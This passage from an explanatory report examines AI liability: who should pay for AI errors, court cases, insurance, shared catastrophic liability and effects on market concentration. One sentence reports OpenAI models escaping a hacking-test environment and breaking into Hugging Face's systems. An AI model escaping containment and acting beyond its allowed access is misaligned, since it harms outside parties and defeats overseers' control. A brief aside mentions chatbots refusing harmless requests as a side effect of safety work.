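Laufer and colleagues also find that safety standards for both companies can leave both better off. In the same example, if the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. They could not achieve this through an informal agreement, because the deployer moves last and would earn more by adding only 0.25.

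### When a professional can check the output

Doctors, lawyers and engineers often use AI for advice and make the final decision themselves. De Chiara and colleagues ask who should pay when AI advice based on false information leads a professional to harm someone else. In their model, a developer chooses how much to invest in accuracy, but buyers cannot see the resulting accuracy. A professional then decides whether to buy the system and whether to check its advice.

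If the professional is liable, she makes the best use of whatever system she has, checking when it is worth the effort and acting only when the likely benefit justifies the risk. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because buyers will not pay for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to reduce the damages it will owe, but the professional may stop checking.

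Suppose a surgeon gains 4 from each operation. For 30 per cent of patients, the operation is a mistake that costs the patient 20 and the surgeon's reputation 4. The system's accuracy is the chance that its advice rests on sound information, and otherwise the advice is no better than a coin toss. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80 per cent of the unsound advice. These are the values that De Chiara and colleagues use in their own illustration, and they give the following results:

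| Accuracy before investment | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Does the surgeon check? | Patients harmed | Net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Surgeon | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Surgeon | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

Making the surgeon liable is better when the system's initial accuracy is 50 per cent, and making the developer liable is better when it is 80 per cent. The better choice switches from surgeon to developer at about 65 per cent. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that liability might need to move from professionals to developers as AI improves.

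Making the surgeon liable leads to fewer injuries at both levels of accuracy, even though the developer invests nothing. A legislator who cared only about preventing injuries would therefore make the surgeon liable in both cases. Developer liability does better at 80 per cent accuracy because more patients get operations they need. Of every 100 patients, 70 would benefit from surgery, and about 66 of them receive it when the developer is liable, compared with 57 when the surgeon is. The number is lower under surgeon liability because a surgeon who finds the advice unsound does not operate, even though such advice is sometimes right by chance.

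Developer liability does not always make professionals careless. A surgeon with more reputation to lose may still check the advice, or may avoid the system because she knows she would be tempted not to check it. If an operation would be worth doing even without AI advice, who is liable does not change how she uses the system. In that case, developer liability is always better, because only it encourages the developer to invest in accuracy.

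A compromise would make the developer liable only if the professional had checked the advice. This rule encourages professionals to check, sometimes too much. It also gives the developer no reason to improve a system that is already so accurate that professionals do not bother to check it. Courts would need evidence that the professional checked the advice and, in some cases, of what the professional found.

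The finding that developers invest nothing when professionals are liable holds only if buyers cannot see any improvement. Some buyers can. Harvey, for example, tests models on its own legal benchmark, so a developer that improves its model may win more of Harvey's business. De Chiara and colleagues show that if accuracy were public, making the professional liable would produce the best levels of investment and checking. Publishing reliable accuracy figures could therefore strengthen the case for making deployers liable.

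### When users trust AI too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies users who can see how accurate an AI system is but may overestimate its accuracy. For example, the system might predict whether a patient has cancer, while a doctor judges whether treatment would help. If the doctor judges the system's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable gives the best result. She takes the right amount of care and pays more for a more accurate system, which gives the developer the right incentive to improve it.

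If the doctor overestimates the system's accuracy, she takes too little care. Suppose the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but she believes it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Considering a case carefully costs $300 and would prevent $5,000 of harm if the prediction is wrong. The care is worth $500 on average, but she values it at $250 and skips it.

Her mistake also changes what the developer earns from improving the system. If its real accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent but she thinks it has risen from 90 to 95, she will pay for only half the improvement, and the developer invests too little. If she overestimates the improvement, the developer invests too much.

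Obidzinski and Oytana find that moving some liability to the developer does not always help. The developer gains a direct reason to prevent errors, but the doctor has less reason to be careful. The developer may even make the system less accurate, because users take more care with a system they trust less, so fewer errors lead to damages. When the developer already invests too little, moving liability could raise or lower accuracy. A negligence rule that requires a minimum level of accuracy could correct underinvestment, but it could not stop a developer from investing too much.

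The right division of liability therefore depends on how users misjudge a particular system, and the evidence is mixed. In the studies that Obidzinski and Oytana review, managers relied too heavily on AI advice, radiologists used it too little, and child protection workers showed no strong bias either way. Users who trust AI too little take too much care, so a rule that suits managers could be wrong for radiologists.

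Obidzinski and Oytana also assume that both sides can pay any damages they owe, though many small deployers could not. Their paper cites earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that when users cannot pay in full, it may be best to make the manufacturer pay the rest.

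## Why developers may face less liability than the harm they cause

The damages a developer expects to pay may be far smaller than the harm its systems cause. They are roughly

harm × chance that victims sue × chance that they win

up to the most the developer can pay.

Suppose strict liability applies to the developer in the earlier example, whose failures cause outsiders $100 million of harm a year if it spends nothing on reliability. If victims sue over 40 per cent of the harm and win a quarter of the time, the developer pays for only 10 per cent of it. It then spends about $2.2 million on reliability, rather than the $9 million it would spend if it paid for all the harm, and its failures cause about $32 million of harm instead of $10 million.

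Many victims never sue. A shopper who loses $300 after the coding agent's mistake may never learn how thieves got her card number. Even if she finds out, a lawyer would cost more than she lost. A class action, in which many victims sue together, can make suing affordable, but only for victims who know what happened.

### Why victims may lose in court

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that American courts have set little precedent on who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful developers have to be. An agent's behaviour depends on both the developer's training and the user's instructions, so the developer and the user can each blame the other.

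In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no contract with OpenAI. A person who did this could face prosecution. But the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil warns that, under current law, agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and no one would be liable.

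Victims can still sue, but they will probably have to prove negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Negligence is harder to prove while the industry has few settled safety practices that a court could compare with the developer's conduct.

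The victim also has to prove that the AI caused the harm. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. OpenAI also cited risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

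Victims do not always need to explain what went wrong inside a model. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. This would help victims of obvious malfunctions more than it would help the café owner, whose chatbot gave her plausible but wrong advice about her lease.

#### Contracts that limit damages

Developers' contracts also limit what business customers can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper. A shop that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if a flaw cost it $500,000. The main exception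 is for intellectual property claims, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer customers protection similar to Microsoft's.

The shoppers never signed this contract, so the cap doesn't stop them from suing the developer. But they may find it easier to sue the shop, and the cap then keeps the shop from recovering most of its loss from the developer. Most small shops also can't tell which agents are riskier, so they won't pressure the developer by paying less for them.

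### The law in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He also said the government would not give developers a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). In October, a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the penalty for failing to do so. This approach relies on courts to make developers careful, but it is unclear when courts will hold them liable.

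Several members of Congress want to settle the question with new legislation:

- **The Hawley–Murphy bill** in the Senate covers hacking by AI agents. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The liability would be criminal as well as civil, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, notes.
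- **The AI LEAD Act**, a 2025 Senate bill, covers harm from AI systems more generally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* explains that deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill's text has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations", which might restrict contract caps like OpenAI's.
- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft House bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

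All three were still proposals in October 2026, and any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. A recklessness standard requires less care than ordinary negligence, so it would give developers little reason to prevent failures caused by ordinary carelessness. Of the three, the CLAIM Act comes closest to the strict liability in the worked example.

#### Lawsuits against OpenAI

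Axios counted a dozen lawsuits in August 2026 alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed new complaints against OpenAI in one week that October. The law firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

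OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since the Raine family sued. CBS News reported that the company acknowledged the model's safety training can become less reliable in long conversations and promised improvements. In September 2025, OpenAI announced controls that let parents manage how ChatGPT responds to their teenagers and receive alerts if a child seems to be in acute distress (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). In March 2026, it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact (Pinkston, *OpenAI Expands Mental Health Safeguards Amid Consolidated California Lawsuits*, 2026).

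The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced these changes. But the deaths also brought intense publicity, which could have had the same effect without any risk of damages. The changes are also weak evidence about less visible failures, because a shopper with a stolen card number probably won't sue or attract national attention the way a grieving family might.

#### The German ruling on Google

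In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the company's arguments that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly.

If other courts agree, developers could not avoid liability for false answers just by warning users. The potential cost is large. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10 per cent of Google's summaries and calculates that this would mean 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure assumes every Google search produces a summary, and most errors harm nobody.

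The ruling does not settle who pays when the developer and the deployer are different companies. In an earlier Canadian case, the deployer, Air Canada, had to honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised a customer.

#### European liability law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's fault led to the harm, but it formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a liability law from members of the European Parliament, who say that recent incidents with AI agents exposed gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the EU's AI Act is sufficient. That law lets regulators fine developers, but the fines do not compensate victims.

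The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software as well as physical goods, applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses.

Victims may also rarely use the new rules. Allen notes that the original 1985 directive produced few cases and even fewer successful claims. The law professor Andrea Bertolini argues that the revision keeps the limitations that made the original largely ineffective.

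### The judgment-proof problem

Even a victim who wins in court cannot collect money the developer does not have. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. In 1986, Shavell analysed how this affects the care a party takes. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so one with $1 billion in assets treats a possible $50 billion loss as a $1 billion loss.

Suppose such a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $10 million safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $500,000 in expected damages, so the developer would not run it.

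A negligence rule would not solve the problem here, because meeting the standard of care would cost the developer $10 million a year, while ignoring it would cost $1 million in expected damages. The developer in the earlier example met the standard even when it expected to pay only half of the damages, but this developer would pay only 2 per cent.

Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that, for a firm with large assets, being unable to pay for harm is mainly a problem in catastrophes. The biggest developers can pay for most ordinary failures, while a single flaw in widely used software could ruin a small developer. No developer could pay for the worst cases, which Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares with Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United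 States an estimated $16 trillion.

The prospect of bankruptcy can also encourage a firm to spend more on safety. If a firm goes bankrupt after an accident, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims, so that spending costs its owners nothing. Trout notes that this could even lead a firm with few assets to take too much care. But the effect is small for rare disasters. In the example, the developer's owners bear the full cost of the safety programme in 999 years out of 1,000.

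Trout finds strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in studies of environmental damage, including from oil drilling. Firms that expect a government rescue can similarly take less care, because they expect their losses to be limited. Bessent's refusal to shield developers would prevent this only if developers believed the government would stick to it after a disaster.

### How insurance can strengthen or weaken care

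Insurance provides more money to compensate victims and can also make a judgment-proof developer more careful. Suppose the law requires the developer in the last example to insure against the full $50 billion loss. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $50 million a year. If the insurer can verify the safety programme, it can cut the premium to $25 million. The developer then saves $25 million by spending $10 million, so it runs the programme.

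Insurance can make a developer less careful if the premium does not track risk. Suppose the insurer sets the premium according to revenue and charges $50 million with or without the safety programme. A fully insured developer then saves nothing by running the programme, whereas an uninsured one would spend up to $500,000 on it to halve the chance of losing its own $1 billion. Economists call this effect moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it with a deductible, which makes the policyholder pay the first part of any loss.

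A judgment-proof developer also has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $50 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. Trout therefore argues that insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem only if the law requires it.

#### Can insurers tell which developers are careful?

The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers have reasons to reduce their policyholders' risk, since doing so lets them charge less and win customers, and they keep the savings when a policyholder has fewer accidents. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

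Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that AI resembles cybersecurity, where insurers largely failed to make their customers safer. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. The questionnaires insurers used to assess customers missed important technical details, partly because customers might have left for a less demanding rival. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower them. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

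Insurers also sometimes helped customers reduce their liability without reducing the risk, for example by bringing in lawyers early after an attack, partly to keep information out of later lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with chatbots and AI agents, but they think insurers may do better with autonomous vehicles because crashes are visible and easier to count.

Trout agrees that insurance does not always improve safety and sets out two conditions for it to do so. First, there must be a problem that insurers can correct, such as firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, competitive pressure to neglect safety or overconfident managers. Second, insurers must be able and willing to reduce losses by more than insurance increases them by making firms less careful. Whether they are depends on the type of risk, policyholder and insurer, and on how insurers compete. Trout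 expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers, because the market does least to prevent those.

Trout proposes requiring the few largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly. A single insurer would not be under pressure to underprice risk to gain customers, as competing insurers may be. It could also examine a few developers much more closely than cyber insurers examined thousands of companies. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring through its own subsidiary, known as a captive, because this may add neither outside money nor independent scrutiny. Trout works for an AI insurer, which could benefit from greater demand for insurance.

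#### Insurers are excluding AI

Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Allen reports that more than 60 American insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, and that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer has proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Not every insurer that files for an exclusion will use it, and AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to do so.

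Insurers struggle to price AI risks because they have little data and cannot easily see how customers use the technology. They also normally rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but one flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of them at once.

Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but usually only up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

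A developer owes the same damages even if its insurance policy excludes them. An uninsured developer with enough money to pay therefore has a strong reason to prevent failures. If it cannot pay, victims lose a source of compensation and no insurer charges the developer for the risk. Small firms may also find it harder to operate without insurance.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the concern about AI insurance is exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. Allen replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and proposes four measures to speed up the process for AI:

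1. The government would build a database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports for routine incidents and mandatory reports for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. Federal and state officials would recommend limits on AI exclusions, and insurers would have to state whether each line of insurance covers AI.
3. The government would prepare to cover catastrophic losses beyond what insurers and the AI industry could pay.
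4. Governments would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems and whose findings insurers could use.

The first measure addresses the lack of data that Schwarcz and Wolff identify, and they also want mandatory incident reporting. The third could make developers less careful if they expected taxpayers to cover their losses. Allen would reduce that danger by making developers and the wider industry pay first, as American law does for nuclear accidents. He cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million of private insurance, followed by a shared fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of IVOs, sponsored Allen's paper.

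### Making other developers pay the rest

Friedman proposes that frontier AI developers share any catastrophic liability that one of them cannot pay. American insurers already have a similar arrangement. When one fails, state guaranty associations use contributions from the others to pay its policyholders. Each AI developer would contribute according to how risky it is, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

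In the $50 billion example, the other developers would have to pay $49 billion. Halving the chance of disaster would save them about $24.5 million a year in expected payments, so together they would gain by funding the $10 million safety programme. The developer that creates the risk would still lose only $1 billion, so its incentive would not change unless its rivals put pressure on it.

The rivals would also have to cooperate. If there were four of equal size, each would save about $6 million a year, so none would pay for the whole programme alone. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices and audits, share safety tools and perhaps insure one another. A law creating the system could exempt these agreements from antitrust rules.

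The formula for dividing the payments could weaken the incentive to be careful. Friedman wants safer developers to owe less, but the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a developer's size. A developer that doubled its testing would still owe the same share. The formula would need a measure of reliability, which insurers also lack.

Sharing liability could also make a developer more willing to take risks if its rivals had to pay before it ran out of money. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can first. That might bankrupt a company with valuable safety expertise, so he also considers a fixed threshold and loans to the company.

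The main weakness of sharing, which Friedman acknowledges, is that it has little effect if courts rarely find developers liable. Suppose victims of the $50 billion disaster had only a 10 per cent chance of winning. The safety programme would then save the other developers about $2.5 million a year in total, and they would no longer have a financial reason to spend $10 million on it.

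## How liability can raise or lower concentration

Liability affects concentration mainly through the cost it adds to each task a developer sells. If that cost is higher for a small developer than for a large one, the small developer must charge more, accept lower profits or leave the market. If it is higher for the large developer, smaller rivals gain customers.

### Spreading the cost of reliability

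Fixed costs such as training and safety testing already favour large developers. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that the market for general-purpose AI models is concentrated in large part because the models are expensive to develop.

Liability can add to this advantage. In the earlier example, a developer sells 1 billion tasks a year, and its failures cause $100 million of harm if it spends nothing on reliability. A small developer that sells 10 million tasks a year with the same failure rate would cause $1 million of harm. For both developers, spending x million dollars on reliability divides the failure rate by 1 + x.

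Under full liability, the large developer spends $9 million on reliability and pays $10 million in damages, or 1.9 cents a task in total. The small developer spends nothing on reliability, because the first $1 million would save it only $500,000 in damages and smaller amounts would also save less than they cost. It pays $1 million in damages, or 10 cents a task.

| Share of harm developers pay | Large developer's cost per task | Small developer's cost per task | Gap |
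|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 cents | 2.5 cents | 1.6 cents |
| 1 | 1.9 cents | 10 cents | 8.1 cents |

An extra 8.1 cents would matter little if each task sold for $5, but it could ruin the small developer if the price were 20 cents. The small developer is also less reliable, failing once in 10,000 tasks compared with once in 100,000 for the large one. If customers move to the large developer, the market becomes more concentrated but total harm falls.

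The disadvantage shrinks quickly as a developer grows. A developer with 250 million tasks would pay 3.6 cents a task, only 1.7 cents more than the large developer. So in this example liability mostly threatens the smallest firms. Their exit would barely change the Herfindahl index, since a firm with 1 per cent of the market adds 0.0001 to it. The greater harm to competition might come later, if one of these firms would otherwise have grown into a major competitor.

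A negligence rule could widen or reverse the gap in cost per task, depending on the standard the court set. If the court required every developer to spend $9 million, the large one would comply at a cost of 0.9 cents a task. The small one would ignore the standard and pay 10 cents a task in damages, so the gap would be wider than under strict liability. If the court instead compared the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent, it would not require the small developer to spend anything. The small developer would then owe nothing, and the large one would have the higher cost per task.

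#### When reliability is not a fixed cost

The two-firm result no longer holds if reliability costs a set amount per task. The small developer could then achieve the same tenfold improvement for $90,000, a hundredth of what the large one spends, and both would pay 1.9 cents a task. Some reliability work does have a cost per task, such as having a person review every document or running a model several times on each task to compare its answers.

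Economists' traditional model of product liability assumes that safety costs a set amount per unit and that harm grows in proportion to sales. Daughety and Reinganum (2016) explain in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* that, under these assumptions, a monopolist and a competitive firm choose the same level of safety. Courts and antitrust agencies could therefore work separately. Daughety and Reinganum show that this result can fail when either assumption changes.

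The assumption that reliability work is a fixed cost probably fits AI training and testing better than human review. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the small developer has to pay for all its own reliability work and that victims recover the same share of their losses from it as from the large developer.

### Data, money and insurance

Large developers also learn about more failures. If a flaw causes an error once in 100 million tasks, the large developer would see about ten such errors a year and the small one about one every ten years. Catalini and colleagues argue that records of failures and near misses are especially valuable because public data rarely contain them and some kinds of failure appear only at very large scale. These records can include a lawyer's corrections to a draft or an engineer's reasons for blocking a software release.

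The best records sometimes belong to a firm that doesn't develop AI. Catalini and colleagues expect banks, insurers and other established companies in regulated industries to benefit from decades of data on past failures. A hospital group with good records of diagnostic errors might be better placed to check medical AI than the developer that trained it.

Larger developers can also cover claims more easily, even when the expected cost per task is the same. If every 10 million tasks carry a 1 per cent chance of a $5 million claim, and each task sells for $1, the expected cost is half a cent per task for any developer. A developer that sells 1 billion tasks a year can expect about one claim a year, equal to 0.5 per cent of its revenue. A developer that sells 10 million will usually have no claims, but a single one would take half its annual revenue.

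Catalini and colleagues argue that once liability makes failures expensive, AI companies will compete to guarantee results as well as to produce them. A company must pay for experts, testing tools and reserves against large losses before it earns anything from its guarantees. Companies with less money may have to sell without a warranty or limit themselves to work where mistakes cost little.

This advantage can grow over time. Better checking leads to fewer failures, which can lower insurance and borrowing costs, freeing money for growth. Catalini and colleagues expect the best human experts to gather in a few companies rich enough to accept liability for the experts' judgements. Free access to good models would not necessarily prevent this, because a company would still need money to cover losses from the models' mistakes. These are predictions from a theoretical model, and the paper does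 not measure how much capital AI companies need.

Insurance could let the small developer exchange its 1 per cent chance of disaster for a predictable premium. But the insurer has to assess the developer first, and the cost of an assessment varies little with the developer's size. A $100,000 assessment would cost the small developer 1 cent a task and the large one a hundredth of a cent. A large developer can also cover losses from its own reserves when insurers exclude AI from their policies.

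Catalini and colleagues think the companies that run AI systems may become better at pricing the risk than traditional insurers, because they can watch failures as they happen. Some may set up their own insurance businesses, which would favour those with the most money and data, while others may work with outside insurers. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent after a specialist company tested it with simulated attacks and certified it. Partnerships like this could help smaller developers if assessments become cheap enough.

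### Why a growing market may stay concentrated

Growth should reduce the small developer's disadvantage. If both developers in the example sold a hundred times as many tasks, the small one would pay 1.9 cents a task under full liability and the large one 0.2 cents. The gap would fall from 8.1 to 1.7 cents. This calculation assumes that the developers spend on reliability only to reduce damages, but they may also spend to win customers.

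In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991), Sutton explains why competition over quality can keep a growing market concentrated. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Sutton distinguishes exogenous sunk costs, which a firm must pay to enter, from endogenous ones, such as research and advertising, which it chooses in order to attract buyers.

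Suppose developers together earn $100 million a year to cover their fixed costs, and each must spend $10 million a year on testing. The market has room for ten equal firms. If the market doubles and testing still costs each developer $10 million, there is room for 20. But a larger market also makes it more profitable to have the best product, since the same improvement attracts more sales. If competition pushes each developer's spending to $20 million, there is still room for only ten.

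Sutton compared the theory with evidence from 20 food and drink markets in six countries. Berry and Waldfogel (2003) tested the same idea in *Product Quality and Market Size* by comparing restaurants and daily newspapers across American cities. Better restaurant food costs more to produce for every meal, while a newspaper pays its reporters the same however many copies it sells. Larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, each with a small market share. Their newspapers were better on average, but the newspaper market did not split into many small firms as cities grew.

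Training an AI model is like reporting a news story in that the work is done once, however many people use the result, whereas a restaurant has to cook each meal separately. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find that economies of scale and scope may concentrate the market even though the leading developers compete fiercely. Sutton's theory explains how both can be true, because competition over quality raises the amount a newcomer has to spend.

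The theory applies to reliability only if buyers can recognise it and will pay for it. The café owner with the misread lease cannot recognise it, so developers gain little from competing for her on reliability. Liability could change this for larger deployers. A bank that has to pay for its coding agent's mistakes has more reason to test several agents and buy the most reliable one. Developers could then start competing on reliability at a level of spending that smaller ones cannot afford.

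### How small companies can escape part of the bill

Small companies have an advantage when an accident costs more than they own, because they can't pay the full damages (they are "judgment-proof"). Suppose every 10 million tasks an AI performs in a year carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 million accident. The expected cost is 1 cent per task for a large developer that can pay in full, but only 0.05 cents for a small one with $5 million to lose.

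That advantage of almost 1 cent is much smaller than the 8.1-cent disadvantage from fixed costs. But if the accident cost $1 billion and the large developer could still pay, the large developer's expected cost would be 10 cents a task, and the small developer's advantage would outweigh its disadvantage. Liability is therefore more likely to favour small firms when most of the expected harm comes from rare disasters.

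*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) presents a formal model in which liability by itself puts large firms at a disadvantage if neither production nor accident prevention becomes cheaper with size. Firms that could go bankrupt also take less care, so in that case lower concentration comes with more accidents.

Large companies can try to gain the same advantage by moving dangerous work into companies with few assets. When Congress was about to remove most limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, some shipping companies prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned one tanker. Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. One Texas oil trader offered, for at least 10 cents a barrel, to own refiners' oil until it reached them and so take on the liability.

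The share of tankers trading in the United States that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6 in 1980 to 45.5 per cent in 1991, according to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite. Most of that period came before the 1990 law, so the law cannot explain the whole increase.

Splitting up a company can also make a market look more competitive than it is. If one owner held all 20 equal-sized tankers in a market and put each in its own company, the Herfindahl index calculated by company would fall from 1 to 0.05. Anyone measuring the effect of AI liability on concentration would need to group companies by owner.

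A large AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest uses to small deployers, but this would protect it only if the deployers were liable instead of the developer. Lawmakers could require every company to prove that it can pay for accidents. This would remove the advantage of having few assets, but companies would then need money to enter the market.

#### When harm grows faster than sales

Liability can also favour small firms when average harm rises as the market grows. For example, as more shops use AI-written checkout pages, thieves have more reason to develop attacks on them, so the expected harm from each page may rise. Hamilton (2000) shows that in markets with imperfect competition, greater liability is then likely to attract small firms, even if their costs are high.

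One plausible reason is that large firms respond to liability by selling less, which raises prices and, in this case, also reduces the average harm from other firms' sales. Small developers benefit from both. It is unclear how often AI failures fit this pattern. Theft of card numbers might, but a chatbot's mistakes about leases probably don't become more harmful as more people ask it about their leases.

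### When large developers face stricter standards

Large developers may pay for a greater share of the harm they cause than small ones do. Their failures are easier to notice because more people use their products, and lawyers have more reason to sue companies that can pay. In the two-firm example, suppose the large developer pays for all the harm it causes, but victims recover only 10 per cent of their losses from the small one. Liability then costs the small developer 1 cent a task and the large one 1.9 cents. The small developer's liability cost per task stays lower as long as victims recover less than 19 per cent of their losses from it.

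Public attention can have a similar effect without a lawsuit. Jagadeesan and colleagues model a new company that faces a laxer safety standard than an established company does, because the new company risks less damage to its reputation. Users choose the AI model that performs best. Both companies have limited training data, and each divides it between performance and safety.

Safety and performance conflict in the model. For instance, a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests might also refuse some harmless ones. The established company has to devote more of its data to safety, which lowers its performance. The newcomer can enter if it has enough data to match that lower performance.

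The first result assumes that the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer faces no safety standard at all. The newcomer still needs only a finite amount of data. If the established company labels a share s of its data for safety, its performance error is proportional to s². The newcomer's error falls with its amount of data, N, in proportion to N^(−ν), where ν is about 0.34 for language models. Setting the two errors equal shows that the data it needs are proportional to

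s^(−2/ν)

If a stricter standard raises s from 10 to 20 per cent, the established company's error quadruples. The newcomer then needs about 1/59 as much data as before.

When the established company's data are limited, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the established company has:

- With a small dataset, the newcomer needs about as much data as the established company.
- With a larger one, a tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement by only about 5.6 times.
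- Beyond a certain point, more data for the established company barely affects what the newcomer needs, because the remaining error comes from the conflict between performance and safety.

The advantage shrinks if the newcomer also has to meet a safety standard. How much it shrinks depends on the difference in the performance the two companies could achieve with unlimited data. Each halving of this difference multiplies the amount of data the newcomer needs by about 7.7 at first, and by about 15 or more as the standards converge. If the standards are equal, no finite amount of data would let the newcomer match a rival with unlimited data.

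In this model, the effect of liability depends on who faces it. Liability that falls mainly on established companies would make entry easier. If courts held newcomers to the same standard, they would lose that advantage and entry would be harder.

The model probably applies less to reliability than to safety measures that make a product less useful. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the newcomer's advantage shrinks as safety and performance become more closely aligned. A coding agent that introduces fewer security flaws is usually a better coding agent, so the standard would not hold the established company back much. A rule that led chatbots to refuse medical questions would fit the model better.

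Jagadeesan and colleagues also leave out whether the newcomer survives after entering. It would presumably attract more scrutiny as it grew and lose some of its advantage. They warn that easier entry reduces safety, because newcomers succeed partly by being less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that a company that delays a model for more testing can lose market share to a less cautious rival.

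### Start-ups and open-weight developers

People who oppose broad AI liability often argue that it would stop new companies from competing. In February 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball made a more general case against it in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Ball argues that many innovative industries have grown up with limited liability, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. Software developers have also been hard to sue, partly because their contracts disclaim responsibility. Ball fears that broad liability could stop the growth of American software.

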